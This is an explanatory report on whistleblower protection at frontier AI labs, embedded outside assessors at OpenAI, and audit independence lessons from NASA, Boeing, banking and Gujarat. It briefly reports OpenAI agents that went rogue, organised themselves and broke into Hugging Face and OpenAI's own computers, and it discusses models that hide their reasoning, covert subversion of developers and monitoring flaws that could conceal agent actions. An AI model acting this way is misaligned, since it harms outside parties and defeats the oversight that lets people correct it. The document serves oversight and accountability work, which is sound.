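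OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was needed. It pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both belonged to the company, so neither met the request for a way to raise concerns with people outside it.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets the employee decide when the other routes have failed. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who later led its Mission Alignment team, objected publicly that product staff would stop inviting safety colleagues to sensitive meetings if those colleagues reserved the right to disclose what they heard. The objection is serious for evaluators who depend on engineers for information. It is much weaker against the second principle, because engineers have less to fear from a confidential report to a regulator.

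### Two earlier disputes over dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that human resources had given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about protecting OpenAI's secrets from Chinese espionage, according to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Even if that is right, a formal warning for writing to the board would discourage other staff from doing so.

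The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation absolutely false. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted the company could keep teenagers away from it. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. An outsider would need to see the complaint and the investigators' findings to choose between these accounts.

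### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang after a leak. On 1 September 2026 the technology site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and within weeks the company was looking for the source.

The three researchers had been campaigning on the same subject. Balesni and Korbak had co-led a 2025 paper on why developers should keep models' written reasoning visible to people. In summer 2026 Balesni wrote an internal proposal that companies should agree not to build models that hide their reasoning, and he discussed the proposal with a director and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak about it to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company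 secrets. Greenblatt later worked for METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak communicated with him about the investigation on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app.

Balesni says that OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Much of this comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three deny sharing any outside OpenAI.

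Balesni and Korbak describe different explanations from OpenAI. Balesni wrote that the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak wrote that the reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, but that he received no details and nothing in writing. He added, "talking to METR was my job". The Indian Express reported that he believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning.

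Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove that access. She also said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI told NPR that all three fired employees had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It again denied that their safety concerns had played a part in the firings, and said that their use of Signal, which it had not approved, was not the only reason. It also said that it agreed with the recommendations in their public letter. METR declined to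 comment to NPR.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. If 50 people knew the secret, and the one who leaked it and 20 others had this setting on, each person with it on would have about a 5% chance of being the leaker. Korbak calls the setting basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But it deletes messages that could clear an innocent person, and OpenAI's policy treats the unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct even if nothing leaks.

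The researchers may have broken a rule and still have lost their jobs because of their views. To find out, someone would have to compare their treatment with that of employees who broke the same rules but had not criticised OpenAI's plans, such as a product engineer who used Signal with a supplier. OpenAI has released no such comparison. It has a reasonable argument for keeping personnel matters private, but that does not explain why it would give Korbak nothing in writing.

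On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Constantin reported that they also asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer by 13 November.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and colleagues who are afraid rarely speak on the record. OpenAI could test his claim by comparing the number of reports to its Integrity Line, and of questions staff put to outside assessors, before and after October.

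### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the largest models. Evaluators clearly qualify, but contractors and training engineers who notice that the monitoring is off may not. Those who don't would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations.

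The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Because the act requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, the evaluator who discovers three days of missing monitoring could use the second ground without having to estimate the potential harm.

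A covered employee may report a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. OpenAI's policy directs staff to the attorney general's hotline, and they need not tell the company first. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The main text of OpenAI's policy provides for an update only when the review of a safety concern ends, so the monthly requirement goes further.

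If the company retaliates, the employee can sue, ask for a court order before trial and recover her legal fees if she wins. She must show that her disclosure probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons.

This would matter if any of the three researchers sued. The act does not list METR, Redwood Research or journalists as protected recipients of disclosures, so the researchers' conversations with Greenblatt would probably not be protected. Their warnings to managers might be, if a court accepted that models with hidden reasoning pose a specific and substantial danger. OpenAI would then have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

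A protected report can also help a regulator who does not know what to ask for. In its November lawsuit, the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. An employee who could name the team, the date and the alert would make it harder for any company to answer vaguely.

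European law goes further in that it may protect employees who go to the press. According to the EU section of OpenAI's policy, an employee may have this protection if she has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that officials would expose her to retaliation.

### Federal proposals

The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Members of the House introduced a companion bill. The Act would protect employees and contractors who report concerns to Congress, federal agencies or their superiors. They could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no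 law.

Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar and his colleagues were still asking Altman for a voluntary promise in late October.

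### Protecting secrets without silencing staff

Developers have good reasons to control what their staff tell outsiders. A new model design may be worth billions to a competitor, and staff can reveal secrets through small slips. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns its staff about meeting titles on room displays, thin walls, and even confirming that they don't have access to something, since an outsider can use that answer to work out the rest.

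Staff are at risk when they have to guess what they may tell auditors. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for this. Anthropic has partly done so by telling its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories it considers likely to leak, such as model architectures. With a list like that, an engineer can answer most questions without fearing for her job.

But Balesni and Korbak were worried about architecture. One solution is to let staff disclose what a design does without revealing how it works. An engineer could tell an assessor that the next model writes out only a tenth as much of its reasoning as the current one, and provide a test to confirm it. The assessor would then know that monitoring had become harder, but a competitor with the same information would not know how to build the model.

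Redactions can hide findings as well as secrets, so the assessor should be able to tell the public whether the redacted information matters. For its report on four developers in early 2026, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers who trusted METR could then trust a conclusion without seeing all the evidence.

A company could also give staff an approved channel to assessors that keeps a copy of every message, so that an employee under suspicion can show what she sent. People will not criticise their managers frankly in messages those managers can read, so the board's safety committee could hold the copies and open them only after a specific leak, with written reasons. Before the company dismissed anyone who worked with assessors, the committee could check whether the company had treated other employees the same way. This check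 would slow an urgent leak investigation, although the company could suspend the person's access in the meantime.

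## Outside assessors working inside the company

Suppose an embedded assessor, employed by an outside organisation, has a desk near Larch's training team. The developer doesn't set her pay, and she owns none of its shares. Over lunch, an engineer mentions that monitoring was off for three days. If the assessor's agreement covers that training run, she can ask for the records and measure the gap. But if it covers only the finished model, or forbids her to publish what engineers tell her, she may be unable to do anything with the information.

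### What an assessor adds, and what the company still controls

Outside assessors can find flaws that a system's builders have missed. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test how it monitors its AI agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and question some of its technical staff. A tester who could only prompt the model from outside would have struggled to find the same flaws.

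Assessors can also compare companies, which a company's own safety team can rarely do. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so its staff may recognise a problem at one developer that they have already seen at another.

The company still controls much of the assessors' work and what the public learns from it. During the pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not disclose the redactions on their own authority. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

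OpenAI has long had a say in what testers publish. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company stated that testers needed its approval to publish the results of pre-release testing, and that it had the final say on the contents of system cards. METR (2026) disclosed in June that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol had required review and approval by OpenAI's communications and legal staff. A right of approval can influence a report even if the company never requests a change, because an assessor who expects a lawyer to delete a sentence may write a milder one instead.

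### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how such terms can limit what assessors learn. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research under contract to METR, worked at OpenAI's San Francisco offices for six days in July and August. OpenAI first invited them for two days from 29 July, then asked them back twice to deal with unanswered questions. They could read the agents' logs only in the building, and they stayed until ten each night, according to *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

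METR's published investigation mainly covers 7 to 13 July, although the incident lasted about two months. During that time the agents also broke into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought this was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for understanding how severe the incident was. The team could not run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either.

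OpenAI eventually shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts, far more than three people could read in six days. The team therefore had AI models read them, including models similar to those under investigation. Wijk said this AI analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. Cotra said the team learned some of the most important facts, such as how the agents had organised themselves, only on its last day. If OpenAI had held the team to the original two days, METR might have published a confident but wrong report.

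METR takes no payment for risk assessments, but it accepts access and tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for using their models. For this investigation, OpenAI provided tokens worth about $400,000 at list prices. OpenAI could also redact the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

Refusing a fee removes only part of METR's dependence on the company. According to a footnote in the report, METR's work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". An unpaid assessor who publishes harsh findings loses no income, but may not be invited back after the next incident. The Decoder reports that in July METR had argued that developers should systematically log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.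 If companies adopted that as a standing rule, an assessor's access would depend less on how the company received the last report.

### OpenAI's programme of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table combines the terms in that announcement, reproduced in full in Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), with details from the assessors' statements.

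| Assessor | What it examines | Systems and records | Staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | People OpenAI has authorised. Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact |
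| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | None named in the announcement | Independent, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | Researchers who can explain the material | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
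| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI researchers, who are its main audience | Findings as the work progresses |

Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while employees were using them, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because the information makes the company look bad.

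METR is free to choose what to look for within the training run, which matters because the worst problems may be ones nobody has thought to list. But OpenAI noted that the work is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Studying one run can't establish whether the same behaviour appears in others. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

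Transluce's first period lasts six weeks, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a second of about eight weeks in early 2027. In the second period, Transluce would also learn how test results affect release decisions. That may be the more valuable part, since even good tests have little effect if nobody uses the results.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve their models, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but its staff would be reviewing their own work if they later assessed those models.

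### Talking to staff and settling disputes

Under OpenAI's rules, assessors' conversations with its employees are off the record, so an engineer can speak frankly without being quoted publicly. An assessor who wants to publish something an engineer said can ask OpenAI to "attest", or formally confirm, a statement on the subject. If OpenAI declines, the assessor may disclose that it declined.

Suppose the engineer's remark about the three days without monitoring reaches Apollo in this way. Apollo could publish it if OpenAI attested to it, or if Apollo could confirm it from records it is allowed to see. If OpenAI declined and the records were outside the agreed scope, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but perhaps not that monitoring had been off.

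If an assessor needs material that could expose a model's weights or design, OpenAI may have one of its own researchers run the analysis with the assessor. This protects the confidential information, but the assessor then has to trust the researcher. A good precaution would be to put a deliberate error in some of the test data and see whether the analysis finds it.

The strongest part of the programme is probably its link to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive unredacted reports, and the assessors and the committee may speak privately at any point in the assessment. An assessor can therefore take an urgent finding to the committee, which can halt a release, without going through the research managers.

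Disputes take longer because they go first to the Safety Advisory Group and executives, who have a set time to resolve them, and then to the committee if the disagreement remains. OpenAI must tell the committee promptly when a dispute is escalated. Since executives appoint the Safety Advisory Group, an assessor who objects to an executive's redaction appeals first to that executive's colleagues.

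Conflict-of-interest rules were still unfinished when the programme started. OpenAI and the assessors are working out how to handle financial interests, personal relationships and cooling-off periods between work at different developers. Reuters reported that AI companies fear an assessor could carry secrets to a competitor. But the same few organisations assess several developers, and a year-long cooling-off period would quickly leave them short of qualified people.

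### The promise of "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's November programme fell well short of this.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may deter the people with the most worrying information, especially after OpenAI's October dismissals, because an engineer who thinks managers are hiding a problem is unlikely to want those managers to know about the conversation in advance.

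Von Arx also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These are often the best record of what staff knew and when. Test results might show that Larch's monitoring was off for three days, but only the messages would show whether someone noticed on the first day and decided not to mention it. OpenAI has reason to keep outsiders from reading all its messages, which include personal matters, legal advice and trade secrets. But it could let assessors search the channels used by the teams they are assessing, with a lawyer removing privileged messages and keeping a list of them.

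OpenAI also approves the individual members of some of the assessment teams, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) A security check is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. OpenAI could be required to give the board committee written reasons for each rejection, to stop it from using the check to keep out a tough critic.

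The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also considered the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised it. He said nobody had a good answer. The three are in dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main point.

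OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both sides can be right, because assessors may have deep access to a few tools and models and still not have the same access as an employee.

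"Employee-like" access is a vague standard, since many employees cannot open the most secret projects. In October METR proposed a clearer one: access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee who studies similar questions. By that standard, an assessor looking for misalignment at OpenAI should have the same access as an alignment researcher there, including Slack and conversations with colleagues nobody has pre-approved.

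### Anthropic's pledge

Altman was matching a competitor, Anthropic, which had already pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Dario Amodei set out that pledge in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as a step the company would take on its own.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports had relied heavily on the company's answers. An embedded evaluator could check an answer about a monitor against the monitor's logs. Outside assessments can also inform the public about more than whether one model is safe. In November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR reported that the assessment raised concerns about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human involvement, and that some people responded by calling for regulation.

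Anthropic's pledge, like OpenAI's, should be judged by its terms: which staff the evaluators may question without permission, whether they can read internal messages, who may redact their reports, and whether Anthropic can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. As a listed company, Anthropic also has to consider how investors will react to a finding, so it would be wise to settle the publication terms before the evaluators have any findings.

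### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator. Certain plants had to have a yearly pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the customer.

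The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system. It made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

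Under the old system, reported emissions clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (tiny particles of dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their conduct depended at least partly on the incentives.

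Emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new system. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move a plant from the middle of a ranking of 100 plants to about 42nd cleanest. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

Because the plants were assigned at random, the new system very likely caused these improvements. But the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, since every plant under the new system had the first three from the start. A developer that copied only the central pool might get much less benefit.

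### How far the result applies to AI developers

Random assignment would prevent a developer from choosing the most lenient assessor. Suppose one of five qualified assessors is lenient. A developer with a free choice can hire that one every year, which gives the other four a reason to become lenient too. Under random assignment, the developer gets the lenient assessor about one year in five, and the others gain nothing by becoming lenient. However, the assessors at OpenAI do different kinds of work, and a draw that sent interpretability specialists to audit incident reporting would waste everyone's time. The industry would need several competent teams in each field before a draw made sense.

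Paying assessors from a central pool addresses their dependence on the company for fees, but assessors who take no fee can still depend on it for access. The equivalent reform would be for a body outside developers' control to grant access on standard terms. A company would then have no more power to refuse a demanding assessor than a plant in the experiment had to refuse its assigned auditor.

Repeat checks would probably transfer best. A second team could receive the same checkpoints and transcripts, without seeing the first team's conclusions, and look for problems the first team missed. But there are far fewer AI assessments than pollution measurements, so it would be better to repeat part of every assessment than to repeat a random sample. If a second team repeats one in five assessments at random, an auditor who slants ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one checked, while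 an assessor who writes only two has a 36% chance.

Measurement is the hardest part of the Gujarat case to apply to AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a technician could compare a chimney's emissions with it. No comparable number exists for how likely a model is to work against its developer. Two honest teams could disagree about whether a transcript shows deception, so a different result in a repeat check would be weaker evidence of bias. Factual checks, such as whether monitoring was on during a training run, are much closer to the Gujarat case.

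The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could punish the worst plants. More truthful reports about a model may change little if only the developer can act on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that companies should not choose and pay their own auditors, but weaker evidence that this change alone would make models safer.

### Independence rules in "Frontier AI Auditing"

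*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) applies some of the same ideas to leading AI developers. It was the founding framework of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits and is led by Miles Brundage, former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The paper has 47 co-authors, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Brundage and his co-authors want to rule out payment that depends on an audit's findings and have auditors disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor or narrowing an audit's scope to avoid a problem. People who move between developers and auditors would observe cooling-off periods. The framework also encourages experiments with other ways of paying auditors, so that they depend less on the companies they audit.

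The November programme at OpenAI only partly meets these rules. Each of its four assessors negotiated its own access, length of stay and right to publish with the company it was about to examine, and the terms differ. Some variation is sensible because the assessors are studying different things, but a standard contract could fix the terms that should not vary, such as the right to disclose that the company has redacted something.

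The framework also defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The second examines the company more broadly, with deeper access, and is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the highest level, auditors check continuously and could detect attempts by the company to deceive them. OpenAI's pilots are probably near the lower end, because assessors who see only the agreed models, records and staff would find it hard to detect deliberate concealment. Stating the level in the system card would help keep readers from mistaking six weeks of work on one set of tests for an endorsement of the whole company.

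### The White House Accord and California's SB 53

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 calls for a board committee, internal controls and an external auditor at each company that signed it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that hires a weak auditor breaks no law. OpenAI said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* took this as a sign that political pressure had forced the company to act.

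Assessing a model is different from auditing a company's controls. If a company requires a monitor to be on before any training run starts, an auditor could check a random sample of runs. If 2% of all runs had run without a monitor, a sample of 50 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 150 about a 95% chance. METR's close study of one very large run may reveal much more about how a model behaves, but it cannot show how often staff skip the rule on other runs.

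As thezvi observed, none of the first four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says it is exploring future assessments of its compliance with its safety frameworks and of its organisational culture and processes. Those would be closer to an audit of controls.

California's SB 53, unlike the accord, is binding. Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. When they release a new model, they must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The act does not require developers to hire an independent auditor, nor does it specify who must pay one. A developer could comply by accurately describing a limited outside test, although customers and regulators could then see its limits.

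The act's requirements for internal controls are similar. A developer must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its framework, and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must then follow what it has published.

SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the documents it requires them to publish. They must describe the kind of information they removed, justify the removal as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers could write the same rules into their agreements with assessors, so that a later investigator could compare the assessor's original text with the published version.

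## What other high-risk industries require

SB 53 makes developers describe their internal controls but lets them decide how independent a reviewer has to be. NASA, aviation regulators, bank supervisors and car makers have had to decide this too, mostly after serious failures. NASA, Boeing and JPMorgan Chase already had rules for independent checks when those checks failed.

### NASA's safety offices and the shuttle programme's money

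On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. Foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing during launch and damaged its heat shield. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. The board found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without analysis to support them, and said little in the meetings where they were supposed to act as a check. It had expected them to be closely involved at every level of shuttle management.

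After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding came from the programmes they oversaw. When the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office independent of the programmes, with direct authority across the agency. NASA created one at headquarters within months, but its head did not get that authority. Safety staff at the field centres, where engineers prepared the shuttles, still got most of their funding from the activities they were judging. Congress's auditors criticised this in 1990 and called for central funding, but NASA had not introduced it when the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003.

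In 2002 a task force proposed that NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body each hold one of "three keys" to every launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not think this a perfect solution, but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop launch preparations. The board went further and recommended that an independent Technical Engineering Authority control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in the aviation press.

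NASA first gave this authority to individual experts, each responsible for one system, such as the orbiter, or one engineering discipline. Headquarters paid for their work from a common pool, and they did not report to programme managers. They had the same authority as a programme manager on questions of human safety, and disagreements went to headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had predicted that its changes would be "internally resisted", and this arrangement lasted only until 2006. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, then moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments, which report to the directors of its field centres rather than to the programmes.

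Since then, before a flight, engineers have had to certify that the requirements are good enough for safe operation, the programme manager that the vehicle meets them, and safety staff that the manager has complied. The 2006 version puts decisions closer to people who know the hardware, but some of those people also do the project's engineering, so it allows more self-review than the board wanted. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* nevertheless presents the arrangement as carrying out the board's recommendation. Under a strict rule that NASA has kept, a safety lead whom a project pays can support the process but cannot hold technical authority.

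Employees who think a decision is seriously wrong can also lodge a "formal dissent". *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) makes the holders of technical authority responsible for guiding the dissent through the process, so the employee does not have to escalate it alone.

In June 2006, in an early test of the new system, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because more foam might come off the tank. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials did not appeal, and the shuttle returned safely in July. Neither official could block the launch, but their objections reached Griffin, who held the formal authority, before he made his decision, and he had to give a reason for overruling them.

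NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reform worked. At the earlier rate of two shuttles lost in 113 missions, NASA would have had about a 68% chance of flying 22 more without a loss. It also redesigned the tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so the flight record doesn't show what effect the new authority had.

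### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has too few specialists to examine every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the design on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but from 2009 Boeing chose and managed its own within a unit that the FAA had authorised. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and they had to apply the FAA's rules while Boeing paid and promoted them.

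Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. In September 2020, the US House of Representatives' transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within about four seconds. At least four Boeing employees who acted on behalf of the regulator, the FAA, knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

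A whistleblower gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when work on certifying the aircraft was at its height. Of the employees surveyed who acted for the FAA, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Perceiving pressure doesn't mean they approved bad designs, and people who felt it may have been more likely to answer. But fear of reporting is a serious problem for any regulator that relies on complaints, because a year with few complaints may mean only that employees kept their worries to themselves.

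In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it at aircraft manufacturers, and made companies that interfere with their work liable to penalties. Boeing also reorganised the unit so that its members were further from the managers of aircraft projects. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress concluded that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide layoffs. For AI developers, this suggests that moving evaluators to a new manager may achieve little if the old one still influences their pay.

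The US airline safety record is some evidence in favour of delegation. No US airline had a crash with heavy loss of life between February 2009 and January 2025, even though manufacturers' employees certified much of the fleet. But that record leaves out the worst result of the system, because both MAX crashes happened to foreign airlines. It also depends on the work of pilots, mechanics, controllers and a century of accident investigators, as well as the people who certify designs.

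### "Effective challenge" in banks

Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011, after the financial crisis showed how wrong such models could be, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued joint guidance on managing them. The guidance was based on "effective challenge", which it defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

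The guidance made this depend on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the model's developers and when their pay does not discourage criticism. They need enough technical knowledge to find faults, and enough authority and support from senior managers to get those faults fixed. The guidance still let developers do some of the testing themselves, provided that someone independent reviewed it critically. By that standard, Larch's safeguards team could test its own filter, but another team would have to examine how it chose the 500 requests and why it removed 15 of them.

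Less than a year later, model reviewers at JPMorgan Chase failed to provide effective challenge. In January 2012 one of the bank's trading offices was exceeding a limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of how much it might lose on a bad day. Staff in the office had built a new model that cut the estimate by about half. They pressed for quick approval, and the reviewers gave it at the end of the month. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that staff had been copying data by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. That mistake roughly halved the volatility used in the estimate.

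The bank lost about $6.2 billion that year on the office's trades, which the model had made look safer than they were. The reviewers belonged to a separate group, as the guidance recommended, but they approved the model while the people who wanted it were over their limit. An evaluator who receives Larch's last checkpoint three days before launch is in a similar position.

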